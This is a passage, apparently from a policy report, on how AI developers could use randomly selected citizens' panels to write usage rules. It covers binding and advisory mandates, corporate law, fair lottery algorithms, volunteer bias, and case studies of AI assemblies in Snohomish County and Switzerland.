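Governments have more experience with randomly selected panels than companies do. In April 2019, after months of "yellow vest" protests that began over fuel taxes, French President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of a Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or for direct adoption as regulations. The promise was unusually strong, but parliament could still amend or reject whatever it received, and the convention's members could not enforce the promise in court.

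The convention delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days Macron accepted 146 and refused three, among them a lower speed limit on motorways and a 4% levy on large dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened some of the accepted proposals when they turned them into law. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a suitable alternative took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours by train. A proposed constitutional amendment never reached a referendum because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. When members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

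Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, dismisses the convention as a failed attempt to get round the protesters' opposition to petrol taxes. That seems too harsh, since some proposals became law in some form. But Macron's "without filter" promise raised an expectation that he did not meet, and a more modest promise might have caused less resentment. A developer could easily repeat the mistake by promising to "implement the panel's recommendations" when its staff will rewrite them first.

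Rentoul is more favorable to Ireland's citizens' assemblies, which he credits with helping politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion. Those assemblies only gave advice. Their recommendations went to parliament and then to referendums, so the whole electorate made the final decision.

In February 2019 the parliament of East Belgium, a German-speaking region with fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, voted unanimously to create a permanent citizens' council of 24 people with rotating membership. The council chooses subjects and convenes separate assemblies of 25 to 50 randomly selected residents, which write policy recommendations. By law, members of parliament must then discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public and give reasons for any they reject. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* describes the region as a testing ground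 for rethinking democracy.

In the table's terms, this is a respond-or-explain duty, which is weaker on paper than Macron's promise. Unlike his promise, though, it comes with a council that chooses the assemblies' subjects, so politicians cannot simply avoid awkward ones. The council also remains in place after each assembly disbands and can keep asking what happened to the recommendations. A developer could copy both features without giving up its final say, but it could abolish its council more easily than parliament could repeal the Belgian law.

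### What the law allows a company to promise

Directors of an American company must take care in their decisions and act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. This seldom prevents them from following a panel's advice, because courts usually defer to business decisions that directors make in good faith and on reasonable information. A board could sensibly conclude that rules with public support help the company keep customers or avoid stricter regulation.

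Making the panel's decision binding is legally riskier. Delaware law makes the board responsible for running the company unless the law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If a contract obliged directors to adopt whatever a panel decided, a shareholder could argue that they had abandoned their responsibilities. But since 2024, Delaware has allowed a company to promise its shareholders that it will seek another body's approval before taking specified actions. A trust that owned shares could perhaps receive such a promise on a panel's behalf, though this would be a new use of the law.

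Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This gives them more freedom to accept a rule that costs the company money. OpenAI's directors could, for example, weigh voters' interests when deciding whether to sell targeting tools to campaigns.

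However, the voters could not sue if the directors ignored them. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company's legal form is therefore not enough to make a panel's result enforceable. Anthropic already lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect some of its directors. A company could give a similar trust the job of defending a panel's results, including the right to sue.

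National laws also limit what a panel can decide for a global product. If a panel voted to let campaigns target voters, OpenAI could not simply apply the result in the EU, where the rules on political advertising restrict targeting that uses personal data. In practice, OpenAI should apply the result wherever it is lawful and publish a list of exceptions by country.

That exception needs careful wording. Meta has to carry out the Oversight Board's decisions unless doing so "could violate the law", and a company's lawyers can often find some law that an action could violate. The charter also bars the board from cases that might lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. A stricter mandate could require an independent lawyer to identify the law and confirm the conflict. The company would then depart from the result only in the country where that law applies, and only as far as the law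 required.

### The case for binding and the case for advice

The main argument for a binding result is that a company free to refuse will probably adopt only the answers it already liked. Suppose a panel agrees with the company on seven questions and disagrees on three. If the company adopts only the seven answers it agrees with, it can truthfully report that it followed 70% of the recommendations, although the panel has changed nothing.

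A developer can make its record easier to judge by publishing its own preferred answers before the panel meets. Readers can then look only at the questions on which it and the panel disagreed. By that test Facebook's users had no success, because they opposed the company in two votes and lost both.

People who prefer advisory panels point out that nobody can hold the members to account. Voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad law, but panel members leave once they have decided. This is a strong objection to giving a panel the powers of a parliament, but a weaker one when the alternative is a company's executives, whom the public cannot remove either. Still, executives remain responsible for the product after the decision and may lose customers or face lawsuits if a rule turns out badly, while panel members face almost none of these consequences.

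A panel cannot foresee every emergency. It might vote in spring to let campaigns run chatbots, and in October someone might discover that hackers can make those chatbots give voters the wrong polling date. A binding mandate needs to let the company suspend a rule immediately, but with limits so that the company can't call any inconvenience an emergency. The mandate could let the company suspend a result for 30 days, require it to publish the reason, and allow a longer suspension only if a recalled panel consents.

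The risk to minorities is more serious. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about three members on a panel of 150. If most of the others found the group's lawful use of a model distasteful, they could vote to ban that use even after a fair discussion. This could happen to adults who write erotic fiction, or to people who use illegal drugs and want to know which combinations are most dangerous. Companies restrict minorities' uses too, as Anthropic does with erotic chat, but a customer can sometimes switch to a competitor with looser rules. Switching would become harder if every large developer followed the same panel.

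One safeguard is to make a panel's decisions binding only when they permit a lawful use, and advisory when they ban one. This protects minorities who want to use a model, but not people whom other users might harm, such as voters who do not want campaigns to profile them. Another safeguard is to require a larger majority for a ban, though that favours the side that wants fewer rules. It is probably better to have an independent committee check each option against basic rights before the panel votes. Every option on the ballot would then be acceptable, and the company would have less reason to refuse the result. However, the committee would gain influence over the agenda.

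Cristina Lafont's objection to panels also applies more strongly when the result is binding, because people can disregard a recommendation that doesn't persuade them but can't disregard a rule.

### Landemore's independent assembly and its critics

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks neither companies nor governments should run the most important panels on AI. In a September 2026 essay, she and Audrey Tang consider how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. They compare the problem to a "stag hunt", in which several hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry.

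In the stag hunt analogy, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one company or country could gain by racing. Each would do better if everyone slowed down, but each will race if it expects the others to. On this view, they need good evidence that the others are keeping to the agreement and a witness they all trust, not a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness because it would represent neither the companies nor the governments involved.

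The argument is most persuasive on trust. A panel convened by OpenAI would struggle to reassure Anthropic, let alone the Chinese government. But independence has a drawback, because only companies and governments could carry out an assembly's decision. The proposal also depends on the race being a stag hunt, because even a trusted assembly would not stop a company that would rather win than slow down with the others.

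In an essay published in August, Landemore proposes a global process for writing a "constitution" for AI. It would start with a consultation run through the companies' own AI models, followed by online discussions between people, and then local and national assemblies that lead to a global one. The constitution would bind only in the way that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Landemore accepts that no court could enforce the constitution and that many countries breach the declaration daily. She hopes that those who refuse to take part would suffer in reputation and lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies.

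At the global level, even a prominent advocate of citizens' assemblies is asking for published advice backed by outside pressure, not a legally binding result. She also concedes that a document based on the views of AI users would have limited legitimacy, because they may not represent humanity. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without starting again. That is a fair point about what can be improved over time, but the women who lived under the first versions were still excluded.

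Landemore's critics have focused on her book *Politics Without Politicians*, which proposes replacing elected politicians with randomly selected citizens. Nwanevu (2026), in *Can We Save Democracy?*, argues that this would take power from ordinary voters as well as politicians. Rentoul thinks Landemore doesn't adequately address whether people would accept authority based on chance, or whether they would feel more excluded if they could no longer vote for those in power.

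These criticisms apply only partly to a panel on a usage policy. Users have no vote on Anthropic's rules now, so a panel would not take one away. Rentoul's question about chance still matters, because a person who loses an account under a panel's rule may not care that the panel was a good statistical sample, particularly if nobody they know has heard of it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics through which people act together. The French case partly supports this. The convention's members founded an association, Les 150, to promote their proposals, but they still could not stop the government and parliament from weakening some of them. A panel's recommendations on voter targeting would be harder to ignore if privacy groups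 and election officials supported them.

### A mandate for the campaigning clause

For most clauses in a usage policy, the best starting point is a respond-or-explain duty with a deadline and a standing body to follow up. This leaves the company responsible for the product but makes any refusal visible. Private advice is too weak if the company intends to say it consulted the public. A fully binding result is hard to justify until panels have a longer record on such questions.

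A panel on voter targeting could be given the stronger override mandate, because the options are few, specific and easy to reverse. OpenAI could commit to adopting the panel's preferred option within 90 days unless three quarters of its directors voted against it and published their reasons. It could also promise to keep the rule for at least one national election, subject to the 30-day emergency suspension and the list of legal exceptions. The three-quarters requirement would go into the bylaws, which would have to prevent a simple majority of directors from removing it.

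The mandate should also cover close results. If a panel of 962 people split 51% to 49%, sampling error alone could explain the difference, and another panel might well reverse it. OpenAI could decide before the vote that a lead of less than, say, ten percentage points would count only as advice, because choosing the threshold afterwards would let the company decide which results to obey.

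## Selecting the panel by lot

Even with a clear mandate, a panel's vote on voter targeting could depend on whom the organisers invite. They must first decide which population the panel should represent, then choose people from it at random, although most of those they invite will decline.

### Whom the panel should stand for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of American adults use ChatGPT, and that 58% of these users but only 38% of other adults would let campaigns target voters with it. A panel of users would probably vote 58 to 42 to lift OpenAI's ban on this use. A panel of all adults would probably vote 53 to 47 to keep it, a margin so small that OpenAI might treat the result only as advice.

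| Population | Clauses it suits | Where to find names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | Rules that mostly affect the user, such as Anthropic's ban on erotic chat | The company's account records | Leaves out everyone else whom the use affects |
| All adults in a country | Rules that affect a whole society, such as those on voter targeting | A population register, postal addresses or phone numbers | Many members may know little about the product |
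| People affected by others' use | Conditions on high-risk uses, such as ranking rental applicants | Usually no list exists | May hear only one side of a dispute |
| The world | Rules on dangers that cross borders | Separate samples in many countries | Very few members from most countries |

Users are the easiest group for a developer to reach, but account records are an imperfect list of them. Some people have several accounts, and someone who uses another company's Claude-based chatbot may have no Anthropic account. Records of active accounts also leave out people who quit because of a rule, and those people may want most to change it.

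People affected by others' use are harder to find. Nobody keeps a list of tenants whose applications Claude has ranked. However, Anthropic already requires landlords to tell applicants that they use AI, and it could ask landlords to include an invitation to take part in the panel. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) describes a pilot by the EU-funded project EU-CIEMBLY that brings together people deeply affected by housing insecurity. Such a panel would understand the harm well, but it probably should not write the rule alone, because landlords and the applicants whom the software ranks first have interests too.

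A world panel of 400 people, drawn in proportion to population, would include about 71 Indians and 16 Americans. That mix might suit a question about how much pandemic risk to accept, but it would be an odd way to decide how American campaigns may use ChatGPT.

A reasonable principle is to draw the panel from everyone the rule would affect. For a rule on voter targeting in US elections, that means everyone eligible to vote, whether or not they use ChatGPT. The organisers can still report users' answers separately.

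### From a list of names to a panel

A sampling frame is the list or pool from which organisers draw a panel. Austria has one of the best, a central register of all residents. In January 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn used it to recruit the Good Council, an assembly that decided how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. Like a panel convened by an AI company, it had a private sponsor and no democratic mandate. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) describes its recruitment in detail.

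The organisers got the interior ministry's permission to use the register, then posted letters to 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over. Each letter carried a unique code to prevent fraud. In reply, 1,424 people registered and answered a short survey about themselves. The organisers set quotas on nine traits, including age, education, income, birthplace and whether the person thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed. A computerised lottery then chose 50 members and, once they had all accepted, 15 replacements.

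Few countries make it easy to draw a panel by lot. German municipalities keep their own registers, so organisers have to choose municipalities before they can choose residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests this step on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. French organisers dial random phone numbers, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) note in *Maximally Random Sortition*. The United States has no population register, so an American panel would usually start from postal addresses, which miss people without a fixed home.

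The Good Council's response rate of 14.2% was unusually high. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) put the typical rate at 2% to 5% in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. At 3%, organisers who want 400 volunteers for an assembly of 40 have to send about 13,000 letters. Organisers who want 2,000 volunteers for a Deliberative Poll of 400 would have to send about 67,000.

### Postal lotteries and opt-in survey panels

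A cheaper option is to recruit from an opt-in survey panel, a market research company's database of people who have signed up for studies. *Obtaining consumer perspectives using a citizens’ jury* drew 15 people from a database of more than 40,000 in Adelaide for a citizens' jury (a small panel) on food labels. By contrast, *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* recruited a jury on drug funding in Alberta by writing to 3,000 people chosen at random from a Canada Post database.

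In a postal lottery, people select themselves only once, when they decide whether to accept the invitation. Members of an opt-in panel have already selected themselves by joining the database, and the organisers cannot know how they differ from people who would never join. Quotas can match the two samples on age and education without removing this difference. People who answer online surveys for money are probably also more comfortable with technology than average, which hardly matters for a panel on food labels but could matter a great deal for one on AI.

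Opt-in panels have advantages, though. The research company already knows its members' age and education, so organisers can quickly find more people from a group they lack. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Ciesla's *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*. Recruiting that many people by post would be slow and expensive. An opt-in panel seems good enough for testing a briefing or getting informal advice. If a result will bind the developer or support a claim about what the public wants, the organisers should use a postal lottery or another equally random method.

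### Fair chances within quotas

Suppose that 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten, in a country where half of adults are graduates. If every volunteer had the same 10% chance, the panel would have eight graduates on average. A quota of five from each group makes the panel match the population. But each graduate's chance falls to 5/80, or 6.25%, while each non-graduate's rises to 5/20, or 25%.

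Giving graduate volunteers a lower chance of selection offsets their greater readiness to volunteer, though it looks unfair to them. If the organisers sent 2,000 letters to each group, and 80 graduates (4%) and 20 non-graduates (1%) accepted, drawing five people from each group gave everyone who received a letter the same chance of a place, 5 in 2,000. The Good Council's targets followed a similar pattern, implying an average chance of about 1.6% for volunteers with a university degree and 9.5% for those with only compulsory schooling.

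Many overlapping quotas make it hard to find a panel that meets them all. Older programs filled the panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. These programs usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues ran one of them 10,000 times on data from each of ten real panels, and for nine of the panels, some volunteers had almost no chance of a place.

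The volunteers least likely to be selected tended to have several traits that were over-represented among volunteers. In the Good Council's pool, for example, graduates were over-represented by a factor of 2.27, people aged 30 to 44 by 1.46, the top income quarter by 1.40 and city dwellers by 1.23. Multiplying these factors gives a score of 5.7 for a 35-year-old graduate in Vienna in the top income quarter. Volunteers with the highest scores consistently had some of the lowest chances of selection under the older program.

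Flanigan and colleagues developed an alternative called leximin. It makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-smallest chance, and so on. In the example with ten places, no lottery can give every graduate more than a 6.25% chance, because 80 graduates share five places. But if the quota allowed five to seven graduates, leximin would always produce panels with seven, raising the graduates' chance to 8.75% and lowering the non-graduates' to 15%. Organisers who want five non-graduates therefore have to set a tight quota.

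There are too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few valid ones and works out the fairest way to divide the probability among them. It then adds another panel that would improve the result and recalculates, repeating this until no further panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel at random using the final probabilities. In the largest of the ten cases, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance for each would have been 6.4%. The least likely volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older program and 2.6% under leximin.

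The final draw can take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted leximin's result into a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits. Each volunteer could look up how many of the 1,000 panels included them. A developer suspected of picking a friendly panel would benefit from doing the same.

Leximin has weaknesses too. It divides the probability among relatively few panels, so the lottery might always or never choose two particular volunteers together. De Azevedo and Gölz also cite earlier work showing that, under leximin, people in a large pool can raise their own chance of selection to nearly 100% by misreporting their traits. A campaign consultant who wanted a seat on the voter-targeting panel might claim to have left school at 16, so organisers should check such answers where they can.

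de Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every valid panel the same probability. This has the same effect as drawing names at random again and again until a draw happens to meet the quotas, which is easy to explain to the public. It also leaves the organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. Their program worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries and produced panels with more varied combinations of traits than leximin did. However, the least likely volunteer typically had a chance of only 0.8%, compared with 5.2% under leximin.

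### Replacing people who drop out

Some members withdraw shortly before the first meeting or do not turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Dropouts can therefore undo much of the balance that the quotas achieved.

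Organisers usually keep some volunteers as alternates. The Good Council paid its 15 alternates €240 for each of the first three weekends and needed two of the 15. Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will drop out. Some select a whole duplicate panel, which is expensive and ignores differences in dropout rates.

Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each panel member's chance of dropping out. Their program simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When the estimates were correct, a group of alternates half the size of the panel restored the quotas as well as the entire pool of remaining volunteers could have.

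The method did less well on real dropouts from three US assemblies, where no approach was clearly best. In two of the three, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out beat the one that used estimated dropout probabilities, although one of these assemblies had only a single dropout. The estimates came from patchy records, so better record-keeping would probably help. Even the simpler version generally did better than methods like those organisers use now.

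The program also calculates which alternates to pick instead of drawing them by lot, and it may favour groups that rarely drop out. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) addresses this by choosing an initial panel that can withstand some dropouts, while keeping each volunteer's chance of selection within limits set by the organisers. In the paper's tests, preparing for large errors in the dropout estimates tended to give worse results than preparing for too little error.

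### How precise a panel can be

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the panel that supports a proposal and n is the number of members. For 400 members and 50% support, the margin is 4.9 percentage points.

| Members | Margin of error at 50% support |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points |
| 250 | ±6.2 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. The size of the population hardly matters, so a panel of 400 measures opinion in a large country about as precisely as in a city. The margin for a subgroup depends on its own size, so if 40 of the 400 members are under 25, their answers have a margin of 15.5 percentage points.

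The formula assumes simple random sampling, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of selection and everyone selected takes part. Real panels consist of volunteers. If 60% of the people willing to volunteer support a proposal that only 50% of all adults support, enlarging the panel will tend to bring its result closer to 60%, not 50%. Quotas and weighting reduce this bias only if the traits they use are related to the opinion in question.

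Discussion also makes the results less precise, because members of the same small group influence each other. Suppose that 400 people talk in groups of ten, and that differences between the groups account for 5% of the variation in their final answers. Statisticians would divide the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. The 400 members would be about as informative as 276 independent people, and the margin of error would grow to 5.9 points.

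Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, list four basic challenges to the claim that panels represent the public: group effects, small samples, biased population lists and low acceptance rates. An assembly of 40 people can still help write a rule, but it cannot show that 55% of the public would support it.

### Who volunteers

In the Good Council's figures, education makes the biggest difference to who volunteers. The share of people with a university degree was 2.3 times as high among volunteers as in the population, while the share with only compulsory schooling was 0.38 times as high. Without quotas, such differences carry over into the panel. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members of Lisbon's assembly, which had no quotas, had more formal education than other residents and more often held white-collar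 jobs.

Quotas can fix the number of less educated members, but those who volunteer may still be unusual. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) measured how far members of a series of Austrian citizens' assemblies on the pandemic believed that they controlled their own lives. Members averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the general population. People who feel powerless may see little point in replying to a letter from the government, and even less in replying to one from an AI company.

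Self-selection may also affect what a panel recommends. *Does Democratic Innovation Reduce Bias?*, a study of eleven local panels in the Netherlands, concluded that their output largely reflected the wishes of more highly educated people. It noted that crime and immigration seldom featured, although they worried many residents.

A panel's political opinions can also be skewed. *Are local climate assemblies politically representative of the macropublic they represent* (2024) found that Conservatives made up a significantly smaller share of Herefordshire's climate assembly than of the county. Organizers can correct for this by setting quotas on opinions. Austrians who thought wealth was fairly distributed had about half the share among volunteers for the Good Council that they had in the population, but a quota reserved 12 of the 50 places for them.

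*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British juries recruited through online adverts. The organisers tried to match the jurors' prior views on fully automated decisions to those of 2,074 adults in a national survey. A panel on voter targeting could similarly have quotas for party and for attitudes to AI. Matching members on attitudes improves attitudinal representativeness, the similarity between members' initial opinions and the population's, but only on the questions the organisers thought to ask.

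### Which remedies work

Generous pay probably brings in more volunteers, though it is hard to say how many. The Good Council paid €1,200 a weekend, and its response rate was more than twice that of Austria's official climate assembly, which paid €100. But the council also had €25 million to give away and international press coverage. Among people who had volunteered, only 8% of the unemployed said pay did not matter, compared with 22% of those with jobs. This suggests that pay attracts people whom panels usually miss, although pay did not remove the education gap.

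At that rate, 50 members cost €360,000 over six weekends. Few public authorities could justify this, as Haselmayer acknowledges, but a large AI developer could easily afford it. Paying through an independent organiser would be wise, so that members do not feel they owe the company a favourable answer.

Changing the wording of the invitation costs almost nothing. Bechtold and colleagues randomly varied the letters sent to 14,999 Austrians. A version that stressed the value of different personal perspectives raised acceptance by about 17% over the standard letter, which asked for ideas and solutions. It also attracted people who felt less in control of their lives, though members still differed from the public. They report that the gain came mainly from people who had completed upper secondary school. However, their analysis appears to compare each education group with everyone who received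 the standard letter, so this finding is less certain than the overall increase.

There is less evidence on practical help. The Good Council offered interpreters, childcare and a paid companion for a disabled member together, so nobody can separate their effects. The share of volunteers born in Turkey or the former Yugoslavia was still only a third of their share of the population. CORDIS reports that EU-CIEMBLY recommends childcare, transport and digital training, but cites no measured effects. These services are still worth paying for, since a single parent or someone who speaks little English may be unable to attend without them.

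Organisers can also visit people at home. The consultancy ifok reports in *Overcoming hurdles to participation* that its visits persuaded some people who had ignored its letters, and that many people had refused because of needs that organisers could meet. However, ifok sells this kind of work and gives no comparison group. Tabero, Khoban and colleagues (2024) set out a design for a better test in *Get out to Deliberate*. Canvassers visit randomly chosen clusters of addresses before an assembly in Southampton, and researchers compare registrations from those clusters with registrations from elsewhere.

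### Small minorities and intersectional quotas

A random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A quota can guarantee the group one seat, but one person cannot show the group's range of opinion and may feel pressure to speak for all its members.

People who belong to several disadvantaged groups are even easier to miss. A panel could meet its quotas for women, migrants and people with little schooling without including any migrant women with little schooling. EU-CIEMBLY argues that assemblies should plan for such overlaps throughout the process. One way to do this is to set intersectional quotas, which reserve places for people with particular combinations of traits.

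Organisers soon find it impossible to cover every combination of traits. The Good Council had 50 places, but its nine traits had 35 categories between them, which can combine in 129,600 ways. Organisers also often do not know how common a particular combination is in the population, as de Azevedo and Gölz point out. A lottery that gives all valid panels the same probability tends to produce more varied combinations, but it cannot guarantee any particular one.

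Organisers could instead reserve places for the one or two combinations of characteristics most relevant to the clause. For the rule on rental applications, those might be disabled tenants on low incomes, or recent migrants without a credit history. If a group is too small even for reserved places to work, organisers could first meet its members separately and then have them present their experiences to the main panel.

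## Running the discussion and drafting recommendations

A well-chosen panel can still give a poor answer if a few people do most of the talking or nobody challenges an expert's mistake. Organisers of Deliberative Polls and citizens' assemblies guard against these problems in different ways.

### A Deliberative Poll, session by session

Suppose 400 people will consider the four proposals on political campaigning. They answer the survey, then receive the briefing. Some will not read it, so organisers often show a video version when people arrive.

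Organisers then assign members to small groups at random, because people who choose their own table tend to sit with people like themselves. Each of the 40 groups of ten spends an hour or more on the first topic, such as mass emails and chatbots. The moderator introduces each proposal, asks for arguments that nobody has raised yet, and gives no opinion. Groups don't take a show of hands, because those in the minority would see that they were outnumbered.

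Before the session ends, each group agrees on one or two questions for the experts. "How often do these chatbots get a candidate's policy wrong?" is a better question than "Is AI dangerous?", because one expert can answer it and another can dispute the answer. Forty groups could produce 60 questions, but an hour-long plenary (a meeting of the whole panel) has time for perhaps 15, so organisers have to merge similar ones. They should publish the full list so that anyone can check whether they dropped the awkward questions.

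In the plenary, a chair puts the questions to experts who disagree, such as a campaign manager and a privacy lawyer, and they answer instead of giving speeches. Members then return to their groups to discuss targeting, agree on more questions and attend a second plenary. Finally, each member retakes the original survey in private. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 Deliberative Polls (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026).

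### Moderation by software

Forty groups meeting at once need 40 trained moderators. Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* instead uses an automated moderator to run small video discussions, so the number of groups can grow without more staff.

Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes software in which anyone who wants to talk presses a "request to speak" button and joins a queue. The software keeps the group to a timed agenda and encourages it to consider more than one side of the argument. It also uses nudges, which can prompt silent participants to speak, according to *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023). It handles incivility through automatic moderation and help from participants.

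A queue stops people from interrupting, but a reply may come three speakers after the remark it answers. It is easier for software to track who has spoken than to work out why someone has stopped. Relying on participants to report abuse is sensible for plain insults, but nine members could report a tenth because they dislike that person's opinion, so a human should be on call to review such cases. The chapter's title claims parity with human moderators, but some of its authors designed the platform, so a developer using the platform for an important decision should want an outside evaluation.

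### How the Snohomish assembly wrote its recommendations

Snohomish County's assembly on local government's use of AI began without any proposals, according to Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran it, in The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers selected 40 residents, but only 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote.

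On the first weekend, members heard from experts and studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some were annoyed to learn how much the county had already decided without them. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, such as a caller trying to report a heart attack to an AI operator that was slow to understand. They then wrote down ideas, posted them on the walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be 5%, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reported.

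On the last weekend, members edited the text on monitors at their tables. The organisers then put each recommendation on a large screen, and members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. With 29 voters, that meant 24 votes, so any six members could block it. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79%. If everyone voted, that was 23 votes, one short of passing.

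Alongside the 35 recommendations that passed, the final report listed several dozen that fell short with between 50% and 80% support, under the heading "broad support". A developer should do the same and publish the exact counts, because otherwise it could truthfully say that the panel had rejected a rule that 79% of members wanted.

High thresholds can favour vague statements. The one unanimous recommendation in Snohomish was, roughly, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which gives officials very little guidance. But more than 95% of members agreed that a county employee must check any algorithmic decision that harms a resident and offer a way to appeal. That is specific enough to put into a rule, and it resembles Anthropic's requirement for human review of high-risk uses.

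Members on the losing side had no automatic right to a minority statement. Jessica Rhodes, who wanted more discussion of data centres' environmental impact, complained that facilitators kept telling the group to get back to the subject. Youngblood replied that the assembly had to focus on the question the council had asked (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some argument the facilitators included them as an appendix. A developer could avoid that argument by letting any five members attach a short dissent without asking permission.

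### How the Swiss assembly narrowed its agenda

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends on a much broader subject, the role of AI in society. The University of Geneva and the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly. The AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the participants narrowed their discussions down to 20 proposals.

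Members spent the first day agreeing on rules for discussion, learning about AI from an EPFL professor, and questioning two members of parliament. On the second day they heard more from experts, then worked in groups to identify the most important issues and voted on their preferences. This produced eight clusters of issues. On the third day they merged some and stopped treating one as a separate theme, leaving five. Five working groups then each took one issue and wrote one or two objectives for it.

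They left the proposals until the fourth day. Each group drafted some for politicians and some for society at large, and the whole assembly debated them and voted where it had to choose. Staff edited the wording on a large screen while the members watched. The members approved only the French text. This matters for a company running panels in several languages, because a small change in translation could alter a rule.

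The proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Others are little more than headings, such as one to adapt and strengthen copyright protection, which is probably to be expected from a single day of drafting on five large issues. A panel writing a usage rule would do better to spend all four days on one clause. The published report gives no vote counts, so readers cannot tell whether the tax passed easily or by one vote.

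### What an assembly costs

Snohomish paid each member $500 for about 40 hours, or $12.50 an hour, which is less than Washington State's minimum wage. Payments to the 29 who finished came to only $14,500. The organisers also posted 15,000 invitations, delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, and used eight facilitators. Five foundations paid for the work. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz shared the cost, but their report gives no total.

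Assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, *AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026). Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 a member. An online Deliberative Poll saves on travel and hotels, and on moderators if software replaces them, but the organizers still have to recruit and pay several hundred people.

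### Do groups drift to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since 1999 that discussion tends to make groups more extreme. If most members lean one way, they will hear more arguments for that side, and people who want the group's approval may move further in the same direction. In 2005 he and two colleagues tested this in Colorado by holding separate discussion groups for residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

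The researchers made those groups politically uniform and asked them to try to reach a joint decision. Deliberative Polls avoid both conditions. Fishkin and three colleagues later examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 Deliberative Polls, and found no regular or strong movement towards extremes. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed questions from four American polls and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This change is small, but Sunstein's theory might lead one to expect the gap to widen.

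An assembly has less protection than a poll because its members must agree on a text and may know how their neighbours feel about it.

### Do confident speakers dominate?

In her 1997 article "Against Deliberation", the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that people listen more readily to speakers who are well educated, high in status and used to making calm, general arguments, even when others have equally good points. Inviting a representative sample does not by itself fix this.

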